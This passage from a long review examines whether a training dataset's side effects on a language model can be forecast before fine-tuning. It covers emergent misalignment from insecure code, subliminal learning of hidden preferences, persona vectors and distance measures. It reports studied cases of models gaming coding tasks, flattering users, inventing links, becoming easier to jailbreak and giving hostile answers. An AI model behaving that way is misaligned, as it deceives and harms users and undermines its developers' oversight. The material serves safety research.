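| "What do you think of my poem?" | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| "Should I put my savings into my brother's bar?" | 4.0 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| "When did the Korean War end?" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "Summarise this report" | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

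The row about the bar stands out, perhaps because the training response calls the user a born investor. The dataset averages 0.8, so the developer would also flag the whole dataset if harmless ones usually scored between −0.2 and 0.2 on this model. Without that row, the average would be 0.03.

The poem example shows why the developer subtracts the model's own response. Its training response is nearly as flattering as the one about the bar, but this model already flatters poets, so it has little to learn from the example. Generating the extra responses makes scoring slower. Kowal and colleagues needed 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 57 seconds for a shortcut that uses only the training responses.

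Kowal and colleagues also derived the score from influence functions, a standard way to estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. After a simplifying assumption about how the weights interact, the influence of an example $z$ on a trait is

$$I_v(z) \approx v^\top M g_z$$

The term $g_z$ describes how the example pushes the model's activations, and $M$ describes how that push carries over from the training prompt to a test question. Dropping $M$ and replacing $g_z$ with the difference between the two responses gives the projection difference. Because only $M$ depends on the test question, a projection score estimates how strongly a dataset pushes the model towards a trait, but not which questions will bring the trait out.

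### The persona account

Developers find trait directions by telling a model to act a part, and it isn't obvious that training would move the model along the same directions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect that it would. A model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users talk to.

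On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, and training on it should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. Hiding security holes from a user is evidence of malice. The teaching version of the insecure-code dataset instead supplies them on request, which is not evidence of malice, and this would explain why it did so little damage.

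If fine-tuning mostly selects among characters the model can already play, a direction found through role-play should also matter in training. Some evidence from models' internals supports this. Marks and colleagues describe a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that becomes more active after training on bad data and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this feature rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared only once the bad share reached somewhere between 25 and 75 percent. The feature was measured after training, so this wasn't a forecast, but it suggests that activations can reveal a shift too small for behavioural tests to detect. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that usable trait directions form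 within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining in the open model OLMo-3 and can still steer the finished chat model.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains. They also warn that features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that later training creates, which would make the evidence for the account look stronger than it is. The account also doesn't predict which character a model will adopt when the data fit more than one, as the list of outdated bird names does.

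Not all text about a character changes the Assistant. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for human-written documents connected to the persona features behind emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from the same content did. This fits the persona account, since a novel that quotes a villain is not evidence that the Assistant is a villain.

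Documents that directly describe the Assistant can change it. Marks and colleagues recount an experiment in which a model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A projection score seems best suited to data in which the assistant displays the trait. It could wrongly flag the novel, and it might miss the statements about Pangolin.

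### How well the scores work

Kowal and colleagues tested whether projection scores identify the rows responsible for a trait. They built four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme political opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong solutions to school maths problems. The researchers ranked the rows with several scoring methods, removed those with the highest or the lowest scores, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the rest. An LLM judge then rated how evil the trained model's answers were.

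Removing the highest-scoring rows made the trained model substantially less evil, and training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make it much more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small selection of rows gave a score around ten times as high. A dataset can therefore seem almost harmless as a whole but contain rows that would be harmful in a different mixture, which is a good reason to look at individual rows as well as the average.

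Projection scores worked well on opinions and medical advice, which resemble the questions the researchers used to test for evil. They worked much worse on the maths errors, where the shortcut sometimes failed to find the harmful rows. This is to be expected of a score that ignores how training on one kind of prompt carries over to another. Influence functions worked better on data unlike the test questions, but Kowal and colleagues computed them using the model after fine-tuning, so they can be used to explain a result but not to predict it. They were also about eight times slower than the projection difference.

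In these experiments, the developers already knew that half of each dataset was bad. A more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, 2 to 3 percent of which are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its score for following instructions from 38 to 67. When Kowal and colleagues trained it on only the 5 percent of the data that the shortcut ranked as safest, it still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. This result is useful for cleaning datasets, although there wasn't much harm to remove.

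Comparing whole training runs is harder than ranking rows, because harmless training also moves a model's activations. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) saved copies of four open models at regular intervals during training. They measured how far each copy had moved along seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They then used these measurements to identify copies that gave misaligned answers more than 6 percent of the time. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.989, missing 1.8 percent of the copies above that threshold and flagging 2.0 percent of the safe ones.

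Nghiem and colleagues tracked seven traits, and a pair of Llama runs shows why. Both runs moved the model about equally far along the main axis of change, but one model gave misaligned answers 4.0 percent of the time and the other 29.2 percent. Only the full profile of seven traits distinguished the two runs. Their task was also easier than forecasting before training, since they could examine each model after training had begun and had calibrated their monitor on earlier runs. A single score computed from the data alone could easily fail to distinguish two runs like these.

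The average score may matter most when no single row looks unusual. One of the methods that Ye and colleagues used to build datasets with surprising side effects scores each row of an ordinary dataset by

$$\log p_M(y \mid t, x) - \log p_M(y \mid x)$$

where $t$ is a system prompt that gives the model the target trait. The score is high if the response becomes more probable when the model has the trait. The method keeps the highest-scoring rows and trains on those, so that many slight leanings can add up to a noticeable change. It uses probabilities where a persona vector uses activations, but the idea is similar. This method and a related one worked better for simple preferences than for open-ended behaviours. Ye and colleagues include screening with persona vectors among the forecasting methods that their datasets could test.

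### Whether harmful datasets share a direction

A single "evil" direction would be most useful if all harmful datasets pushed models the same way. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that different harmful datasets largely did push models in the same direction. They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Most similarities were above 0.8.

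Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of data, including datasets that they had rewritten from ordinary conversation into code.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
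| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The format of the data seems to matter more than the subject. One dataset gives dangerous medical advice and another expresses a taste for out-of-tune recorders, but both consist of conversational answers, and their directions are nearly the same. When Li and colleagues turned advice into code, or code into advice, while keeping the content the same, the misalignment caused by training fell by 52.5 percent on average.

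They then tried to repair an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice by removing a misalignment direction from its activations. The model originally gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28 percent. One would expect removing an unrelated direction to make little difference. This was a single experiment on one model, but it shows that a direction from one dataset can badly mislead a developer working with another.

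These results are only indirect evidence against projection scores, because Li and colleagues took their directions from models that had already been through bad training, whereas a trait direction comes from the untrained model and stays the same for every dataset. But if two datasets push a model in unrelated directions, no single trait direction can match both closely, since its similarity with each would be about 0.7 at best. A developer who relies on one "evil" direction may therefore underestimate the effect of some harmful datasets. One response is to use several traits, as Nghiem and colleagues did. Li and colleagues prefer to drop general directions and measure how far each test prompt lies from the training data.

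### Finding concepts without naming them first

A projection score can only detect a trait that developers have thought to look for, and few would think to check a list of birds for signs of the nineteenth century. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies traits from the data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network trained to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable things, such as a refusal or a passage of scripture. The researchers grouped features that tend to occur together into clusters, which capture broader concepts.

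They applied this to preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen response and a rejected one. A common training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the chosen responses more probable relative to the rejected ones. In theory, the ideal result of such training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before training, $r$ is the reward that the preferences imply, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move. If the reward is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, the model should come to express the concepts that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. The rejected response has the same role here as the model's own response in a projection score.

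To find those concepts, Bhalla and colleagues sorted the response pairs into groups with similar content. For each group and each cluster of features, they measured how much more often the features appeared in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, and subtracted the same measure for the rest of the dataset:

$$\Delta = \text{average}_{\text{in group}}(u) - \text{average}_{\text{outside group}}(u)$$

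Here $u$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected response in a single pair. The subtraction removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as a tendency for chosen responses to be longer. The researchers then compared the two averages with a statistical test and kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data. A language model described each cluster in words. In a second version, the researchers started from a type of prompt, such as physics questions, and looked for what distinguished the chosen responses to those prompts.

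Bhalla and colleagues tested their predictions on Dolci, a public dataset that the makers of the Olmo models use. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary supervised fine-tuning, predicted what DPO on Dolci would change, and then ran the DPO. Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how much the features changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). When they analyzed the data by type of prompt, the figure was 58 percent. Many of those types make up only about 0.1 percent of the data, so their effects are harder to detect. The researchers measured both figures on prompts from Dolci, so neither measures how well the method predicts side effects on other subjects.

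The prediction about safety was tested outside the dataset. The analysis found many pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request, which suggested that DPO would make the model easier to jailbreak. After training, standard safety tests showed that it was. The model also refused harmless requests less often, so it seems to have become more compliant in general. The same happened with three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

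The analysis by type of prompt led to four more specific predictions, and all four behaviours increased after DPO:

- flattering users who propose speculative physics theories
- writing fan fiction with questionable content
- recognising which benchmark a question comes from
- adding web links to answers on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented

Bhalla and colleagues picked out these cases as especially interesting, so four successes out of four don't measure the method's accuracy. The physics case also shows that such a forecast must be read narrowly. DPO made little difference on general tests of sycophancy because the model was already very sycophantic.

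The researchers found it harder to identify the rows responsible for a behaviour than to identify the behaviour itself. They removed the examples of questionable fan fiction from the preference data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found far more such examples in the data for the earlier supervised stage. They suspect that the model had already learned the behaviour there and that other related examples in the preference data then strengthened it.

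### How far a behaviour spreads beyond its training prompt

A developer who knows which behaviour a dataset will teach may still not know whether the model will show it only under the system prompt used in training or under others too. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour under every system prompt, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. If so, training under a prompt that brings out something close to the default persona should change behaviour under every prompt, while training under a more unusual prompt should have a more local effect.

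They measured closeness before any fine-tuning. For each system prompt $s$, they ran the model on 10,000 web texts and averaged its activations at the last token of the input, which gave a vector $\mu(s)$. The distance from the default persona is then

$$d(s, s_0) = 1 - \cos\left(\mu(s), \mu(s_0)\right)$$

averaged over several layers, where $s_0$ stands for the model's default set-up with no added system prompt. After fine-tuning, they calculated how narrowly the behaviour had stayed put by taking its rate under the training prompt and subtracting its average rate under other prompts.

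Across the 120 models that Zhao and colleagues trained, behaviours learned further from the default persona spread less to other system prompts. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance would explain roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. This makes distance a useful predictor, given that measuring it doesn't involve the training responses, but it only predicts spread between system prompts, not from one subject to another.

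The researchers also deliberately reduced the distance, from 0.0221 to 0.0014, by training Qwen3-4B to respond to web text under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. They then taught it new behaviours under the playful prompt. The gap in sycophancy between the playful prompt and other prompts fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points, and the gap in cheating on coding tasks fell from 18.5 to about zero. For mentions of goblins, the gap fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Matching the playful prompt to other characters instead of the default mostly had a weaker effect.

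Earlier fine-tuning can have a similar effect by accident. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on one behaviour without a system prompt, behaviours it later learned under other prompts spread more widely. The change was largest when both stages taught the model to mention goblins, partly because the first stage had already taught it to mention them everywhere. A company that fine-tunes a model in several stages would therefore need to measure these distances again before each stage.

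## Can the untrained model's internal response to a dataset forecast its later behaviour?

Two methods from 2026 use the dataset as a whole and don't require the developer to name a trait first. Both run the untrained model over the training examples and average its activations. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and uses its answers as the forecast. Li and colleagues measure how far each test question lies from the average, and expect the nearest questions to get the most harmful answers after training. The developer still has to choose the questions and decide what to count in the answers.

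### Adding a dataset's average to the model

In the method of Wang and colleagues, the untrained model reads each of the $n$ training examples, and the developer records its activation at the last token, when it has processed the whole example. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the activation for example $i$ at layer $l$, the average is

$$h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

The developer then asks the untrained model a test question and adds a multiple of this average to its normal activation $a^{(l)}$ at every layer:

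$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, h^{(l)}$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ sets how strongly the data influence the answer. The forecast is the share of answers to the $m$ test questions that show the behaviour:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Phi\big(M(x_j; \tilde{a})\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is 1 if the answer to question $x_j$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The hope is that a faint tendency shared by all the examples survives the averaging, while most of the differences between examples cancel out.

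The researchers tested this on subliminal learning, where reading the data is of little use. The responses in their four datasets came from a model that had been told to love pandas, Ronald Reagan, New York City or the UK. People and language models had removed every example visibly connected to the subject. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each dataset and asked each resulting model for its favourite animal, leader or place.

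| Subject of the hidden preference | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but missed most of the rise, and the forecast for New York was in the wrong direction. All four forecasts were between 7 and 13 percentage points above the starting rate, while the real changes ranged from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 89. Adding ten points to every starting rate would have been almost as accurate. The method ranked the four changes correctly, but its forecast changes for Reagan and pandas differed by less than half a point, as did those for the UK and New York.

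Training on ordinary data, with no hidden preference, reduced the model's preference for New York even more than training on the New York data did, to 0.8 percent. Relative to that run, the New York data raised the preference slightly. The added average may therefore have captured the hidden preference but missed a much larger effect of fine-tuning itself, which would partly explain the failed New York forecast. The method also forecast no notable change for the ordinary data, but the preference fell by 75 points.

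Results on a second model were similar to those for Reagan. After training on the panda data, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct named pandas 63.4 percent of the time, compared with a forecast of 23.2 percent. The forecast was too low but still more informative than reading the data. GPT-4o found no sign of the hidden preferences in the data, even though its instructions explained subliminal learning and listed what to look for.

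### The choice of multiplier

The forecast depends heavily on $\alpha$. With an average taken from 32 of the Reagan examples, Wang and colleagues got these rates:

| Multiplier | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming Reagan | 3.6% | 4.4% | 9.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 3.2% |

Adding the average made Reagan more popular and subtracting it made him less popular, which is some evidence that the average contains the preference. At 3, the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. Four examples were enough to show the upward trend, but using 256 didn't bring the forecast any closer to the 98.4 percent that training produced.

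For their main results, the researchers tried multipliers from 0 to 8 and reported the best one. If "best" means closest to the result of training, a developer could choose the multiplier only after training the model, so the reported number is not a forecast. The researchers also describe the best multiplier as the largest one at which the model remains coherent while showing the behaviour as strongly as possible. A developer could apply that rule before training, but it favours forecasts of an increase. A multiplier of zero leaves the model unchanged, so the highest rate in the range can never be below the starting rate, and this rule could not have produced a forecast of the fall for New York.

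A fairer test would be to choose the multiplier using some datasets and then apply it to others. The researchers also treated any predicted change below a threshold as a failure to detect anything. This threshold varied with the model and task, so a developer would have to set it in advance too.

The results on safety were weaker. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on four more datasets and sent it 200 prompts designed to make a model produce unsafe content.

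| Training data | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 40.75% | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 40.75% | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 40.75% | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code | 40.75% | 45.40% | 44.85% |

Secure code made the model less safe than insecure code did. This can happen because the test measures how well a model resists attacks, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken that resistance whatever the data contain. The forecast was also worse for secure code, but by only 0.2 percentage points, or about four answers in 2,000. Of the four datasets, the two that did the most damage had the lowest forecasts of harm.

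The direction of the change was no more informative. For the instructions that included safety topics, adding twice the average raised the unsafe rate to 47.25 percent, and subtracting twice the average raised it to 48.0 percent. If the average made unsafe answers more likely, subtracting it should have made the model safer. The forecast may reflect how easily any disturbance of this size disrupts the model's refusals, although random vectors lowered the rate to 35.7 percent.

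The method is faster than fine-tuning. A forecast for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds on one GPU, the type of chip used for training, compared with 2,519 seconds to fine-tune on the panda data and 1,708 on the New York data. For a 12-billion-weight Gemma model, a forecast took about a tenth as long as training. A developer who had to calibrate the multiplier on several real training runs would save less time.

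Forecasting would also be harder with realistic data. Every example in the four preference datasets came from the biased model. If only 2 percent did, the hidden preference would contribute a fiftieth as much to the average. A developer couldn't compensate with a multiplier fifty times as large, because the model's output stops making sense at a multiplier of around 3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be more difficult and leave it to later work.

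### Why adding a vector can imitate training

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to expect something like this method to work for hidden preferences. It studies models that learn a preference from number sequences generated by another model. Telling the model that generates the numbers "You love cats" shifts its activations in a roughly constant direction. When a copy of the original model trains on those numbers, its activations come to shift in a similar direction. Adding that direction to an untrained model's activations gives it much of the same preference.

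The researchers used this to forecast which preferences would spread. For each of 16 animals, they subtracted the model's average activations under a neutral system prompt from its average under one that told it to love the animal. They then added the difference to the untrained model's activations and recorded how often it named the animal. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this frequency correlated at 0.75 with how often a trained copy named the animal. Adding the difference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs had no effect, and neither did training on the corresponding numbers. The method also predicted a preference for peacocks, which had not appeared after two passes through the data but had after ten.

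These forecasts needed the prompt that had created the preference, which a developer screening unfamiliar data wouldn't have. Wang and colleagues use only the average of the data, but that average also contains everything the examples have in common with other text. This shared part can be very large. In one layer of Gemma-3-27B, Li and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.99 between test questions and the average of the training prompts. Adding such an average would mostly strengthen activations that almost any text produces. Subtracting the average of an ordinary dataset first should leave more of what is distinctive about the data.

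The explanation also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. Wang and colleagues used low-rank training for the hidden preferences but updated all the weights in the safety experiments, so there was less reason to expect an added vector to work in those experiments.

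Narrow fine-tuning often shifts activations in a recognisable way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after training and found that the difference contained information about the training data, even on unrelated text. Adding more of this difference to the activations made the model write text that resembled the data. But a developer can measure the difference only after training, and an average of activations computed beforehand may point in a different direction.

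### Finding a hidden trait without forecasting its effect

A different use of the untrained model produces a description in words. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the system prompt that makes a dataset most probable. They minimise the usual training loss, but change the prompt $s$ and leave the weights alone:

$$\min_s\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_M(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

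One method first fits a "soft prompt", made of 128 adjustable vectors in place of words, to the data. Researchers then ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which often yields a readable sentence, and build up a full prompt by keeping the sentences that reduce the loss most. On number sequences generated by models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 attempts produced a prompt that named the animal. A language model that proposed prompts after seeing some of the data and the scores of earlier attempts never named the animal.

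The method could usefully warn that a dataset carries a preference, but it doesn't forecast whether a model will learn it. It found the animal even in datasets that barely changed the model trained on them, as happened with two Llama models. Hu and colleagues suspected that the usual training recipe couldn't use the information. When they added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt during training and testing, the Llama models did learn the preference. So whether a dataset instills a preference can depend on the training recipe. The method also misses much of what a large dataset teaches, because a single prompt may capture only the most obvious effect.

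### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues tested their distance forecast as follows:

1. Run the untrained model on every training prompt, record a middle layer's activation at the last token, and average the results to get the centre of the training data, $\mu$.
2. Do the same for each test question $q$ to get its activation $a(q)$.
3. Calculate the distance between them:

$$d(q) = 1 - \cos\big(a(q), \mu\big)$$

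4. Fine-tune the model, let it answer the test questions, and have GPT-5.4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100.

The test questions came from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares language models. Many real requests give a model little opportunity to be malicious, so from 2,000 questions the researchers kept the 822 that a model told to be evil had answered in a clearly harmful way. They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, using 12 combinations of model and dataset.

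The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was negative in all 12 and averaged −0.73. For the untrained models' answers to the same questions, it averaged only −0.07, so the questions near the data were not simply ones these models already answered badly. The pattern also held on the 2,000 unfiltered questions.

The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method would forecast behaviour, because Li and colleagues reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination, and nobody can identify that layer before training. They also found a negative correlation across many layers, so the choice of layer affects the strength of the result more than its direction. The choice of distance measure can matter more. When they used straight-line distance on a Gemma model trained on insecure code, the correlation changed sign, because in that model the distance mostly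 reflected how large the activations were. A developer using that measure would have looked for problems in the wrong places.

How open-ended a question is may also be a confounder. A request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence, and for the three advice datasets, open-ended questions also tended to lie closer to the training data. Distance might therefore partly reflect how much freedom a question allows. The insecure-code results are more convincing because the researchers found no such pattern there.

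Zhang and colleagues found related evidence by measuring each test question's activations along 150 random directions before fine-tuning. They used these measurements to fit a statistical model of the alignment scores after fine-tuning, and it explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting. This shows that a question's activations contain information about how the answer will change, but it was not a forecast, because they had to train the models to get the scores.

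### What distance can and cannot forecast

A simplified model with one layer of weights shows why distance should matter. Suppose the layer multiplies an activation by a matrix $W$. Training on prompts with activations $a_i$ changes the matrix by $-\eta\sum_i g_i a_i^\top$, where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $g_i$ depends on the gap between the model's response and the training response. If all the responses push in about the same direction $g$, the effect on a test question with activation $b$ is

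$$\Delta W\, b = -\eta\, g \sum_i (a_i \cdot b) = -\eta\, n\, g\, (\mu \cdot b)$$

The push $g$ comes from the responses, and how much of it reaches the test question depends on how closely the question's activation matches that of the average training prompt. This is only a rough guide, because a real network has many layers and its activations change during training. But Zhang and colleagues found that the more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly they shifted after fine-tuning, at least when measured at the last token.

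Distance covers only the second factor in this product. The main version of the measurement does not use the training responses, so replacing every harmful answer in a dataset with a good one would leave all the distances the same. The secure-code and insecure-code datasets that Costa and Vicente used contain the same requests, so they would get identical forecasts despite their very different effects. A developer who knows that a dataset causes misbehaviour can therefore use distance to predict where it is likely to appear, but cannot use distance to predict whether a dataset will cause misbehaviour in the first place.

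The same limit applies when comparing models. Training on insecure code did not misalign the ordinary Qwen chat model, but a developer could still have ranked every question by its distance from that code. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they trained GPT-OSS, a 120-billion-parameter open model, on insecure code. The model gave few harmful answers, which may be why the correlation was weaker.

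Developers would naturally use the projection score to decide what to test. If a dataset scores high, they could test the trained model first on the questions nearest to the data.

### Changing only the format

If closeness to the test questions matters, data that look more like those questions should cause more misalignment. Li and colleagues tested this by rewriting datasets while keeping their content. In the original dataset of unpopular tastes, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and it says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the assistant writes one that returns the same sentence. They similarly turned bad medical advice into code, and insecure code into programming advice.

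Misalignment fell in every model and dataset tested, by 52.5 percent on average. Distance could explain the drop for medical advice and unpopular tastes, since code is less like the conversational test questions. But turning insecure code into advice should have brought it closer to those questions, so misalignment should have risen if distance were the cause.

One possible reason is that the rewriting changed more than the format. In the original code data, the assistant inserts a security flaw without comment. In the advice version of one example, it openly recommends the flawed pattern and dismisses the fix as "unnecessary fussiness", which could look like carelessness rather than the sabotage suggested by the original. The experiment still shows that a forecaster needs to consider more than a dataset's subject, but the change in distance can't explain all of the drop.

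### When the wording changes

Distance predicts the model's behaviour across questions about different things, but not across different versions of the same question. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment experiment, in 200 different ways. The meaning stayed much the same, but the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers differed between versions of a question by an average spread of 52 to 74 points on the 100-point scale, depending on the model.

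To predict these differences, they looked for a direction specific to each combination of model and dataset. They took the untrained model's activations $x_i$ for the 822 questions, averaged over the response, subtracted the centre of the training data, and found the direction $v$ that best predicted the trained model's harmfulness scores $y_i$:

$$v = \arg\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((x_i - \mu)\cdot w - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

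The last term discourages extreme solutions. They then tested the direction on the versions with added tokens and on 100 paraphrases of the eight questions. A successful prediction gives a negative correlation for distance and a positive one for the fitted direction.

| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Added tokens | −0.06 | +0.53 |
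| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.10 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.12 | +0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.33 |

The fitted direction was clearly better, but finding it requires the trained model's answers to hundreds of questions. A developer can therefore use it to guess how an existing model will respond to new wording, but not to decide whether to train that model. The results are discouraging for forecasts made before training. Distance can suggest that questions about money are riskier than questions about grammar, but a stray token at the end of a question may matter as much as its topic.

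### The argument over personas

Li and colleagues take their results as evidence that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of an evil persona. They argue that if a model had become evil in general, its harmfulness shouldn't depend on how close a question is to the training data. They also cite the effect of format and the misalignment directions that fail to transfer between datasets. To see what a general persona would look like, they used a system prompt to tell untrained models to be evil and calculated the same correlation with distance from the insecure code.

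| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 |

The average correlation for the models told to be evil is close to zero (−0.08), but the four results differ greatly, and Olmo's correlation is as strong as it was after fine-tuning. When told to be evil, Olmo apparently gives its worst answers to questions that happen to lie near the insecure code, even though it has never trained on that code. For Olmo, the distance pattern therefore can't be used to distinguish a persona from ordinary generalisation.

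The comparison also assumes that a persona learned in training would behave like one imposed by an instruction. A system prompt that tells a model to be evil applies equally to every question. Fine-tuning on insecure code gives the model evidence about its character only in coding conversations, and the model may apply what it learned most strongly in similar ones. The persona selection model allows the Assistant's character to show more in some conversations than in others. On this reading, the persona determines what kind of answer the model gives, and a question's distance from the training conversations affects how often the model gives that kind of answer.

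The format result fits this reading too. An assistant that says it loves out-of-tune recorders reveals something about itself, while one that writes a function containing the same words may only be completing a task. Distance alone doesn't explain why flawed code should lead to remarks about enslaving humans rather than to careless answers. Data from Chen and colleagues provide some support for a broad change of character. The more strongly and deliberately a dataset seemed to push towards any one kind of failure, the more kinds of failure appeared after training, with a correlation of 0.79.

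Li and colleagues have a stronger case against a simpler version of the persona account, in which training makes the model uniformly evil from then on, because their fine-tuned models were far from that. A better test of the persona and distance accounts would use data whose side effects neither was designed to explain. Ye and colleagues suggest testing both on their own collection.

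## Can experts or language models foresee the effect by reading the data?

A forecaster who can't see inside a model can still read its training data and ask what sort of assistant would give such responses, as the persona account suggests. This seems to work for insecure code in hindsight, but it is less clear that people would have predicted the result beforehand.

### What experts expected

Before publishing the insecure-code result, Betley and colleagues asked researchers who didn't know the outcome to predict it, and the researchers did not expect what happened. Evans cited this survey when people on Twitter called the result obvious. One of them had argued that a model deliberately trained to undermine human interests in one area would naturally do so in others. *On Emergent Misalignment*, which recounts the exchange, sides with Evans and suggests that most of them were misremembering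 what they had thought before. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Qureshi, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls the survey "a little survey" and says he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the result.

Experts disagreed about whether the result was surprising, even after seeing it. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published for the paper, one referee called the jump from insecure code to hostility towards humans "very surprising". Another thought earlier work explained it, partly because researchers had already found a single direction in models' activations that controls refusals, so narrow training might remove refusals everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that a model without refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, whereas their model gave harmful answers to people who hadn't asked for anything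 harmful. Someone who used the refusal explanation to forecast the result would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

Betley and colleagues told the referees that OpenAI's safety classifiers for fine-tuning data had also failed to recognise their datasets as malicious.

Evans's group discovered the effect of the outdated bird names by accident, while trying to understand other odd results. He thinks researchers are probably getting better at predicting such effects, because they have more examples to learn from and better tools for looking inside models. But he also thinks the problem is getting harder, because more capable models pick up more from their data and find cleverer ways to cheat on tasks.

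The survey and the referees' comments don't show how often experts are right, because they concern a single result that became famous for being surprising. Researchers have less reason to publish cases where training did what everyone expected. Measuring how well experts predict requires many datasets with known effects.

### Building a test for readers

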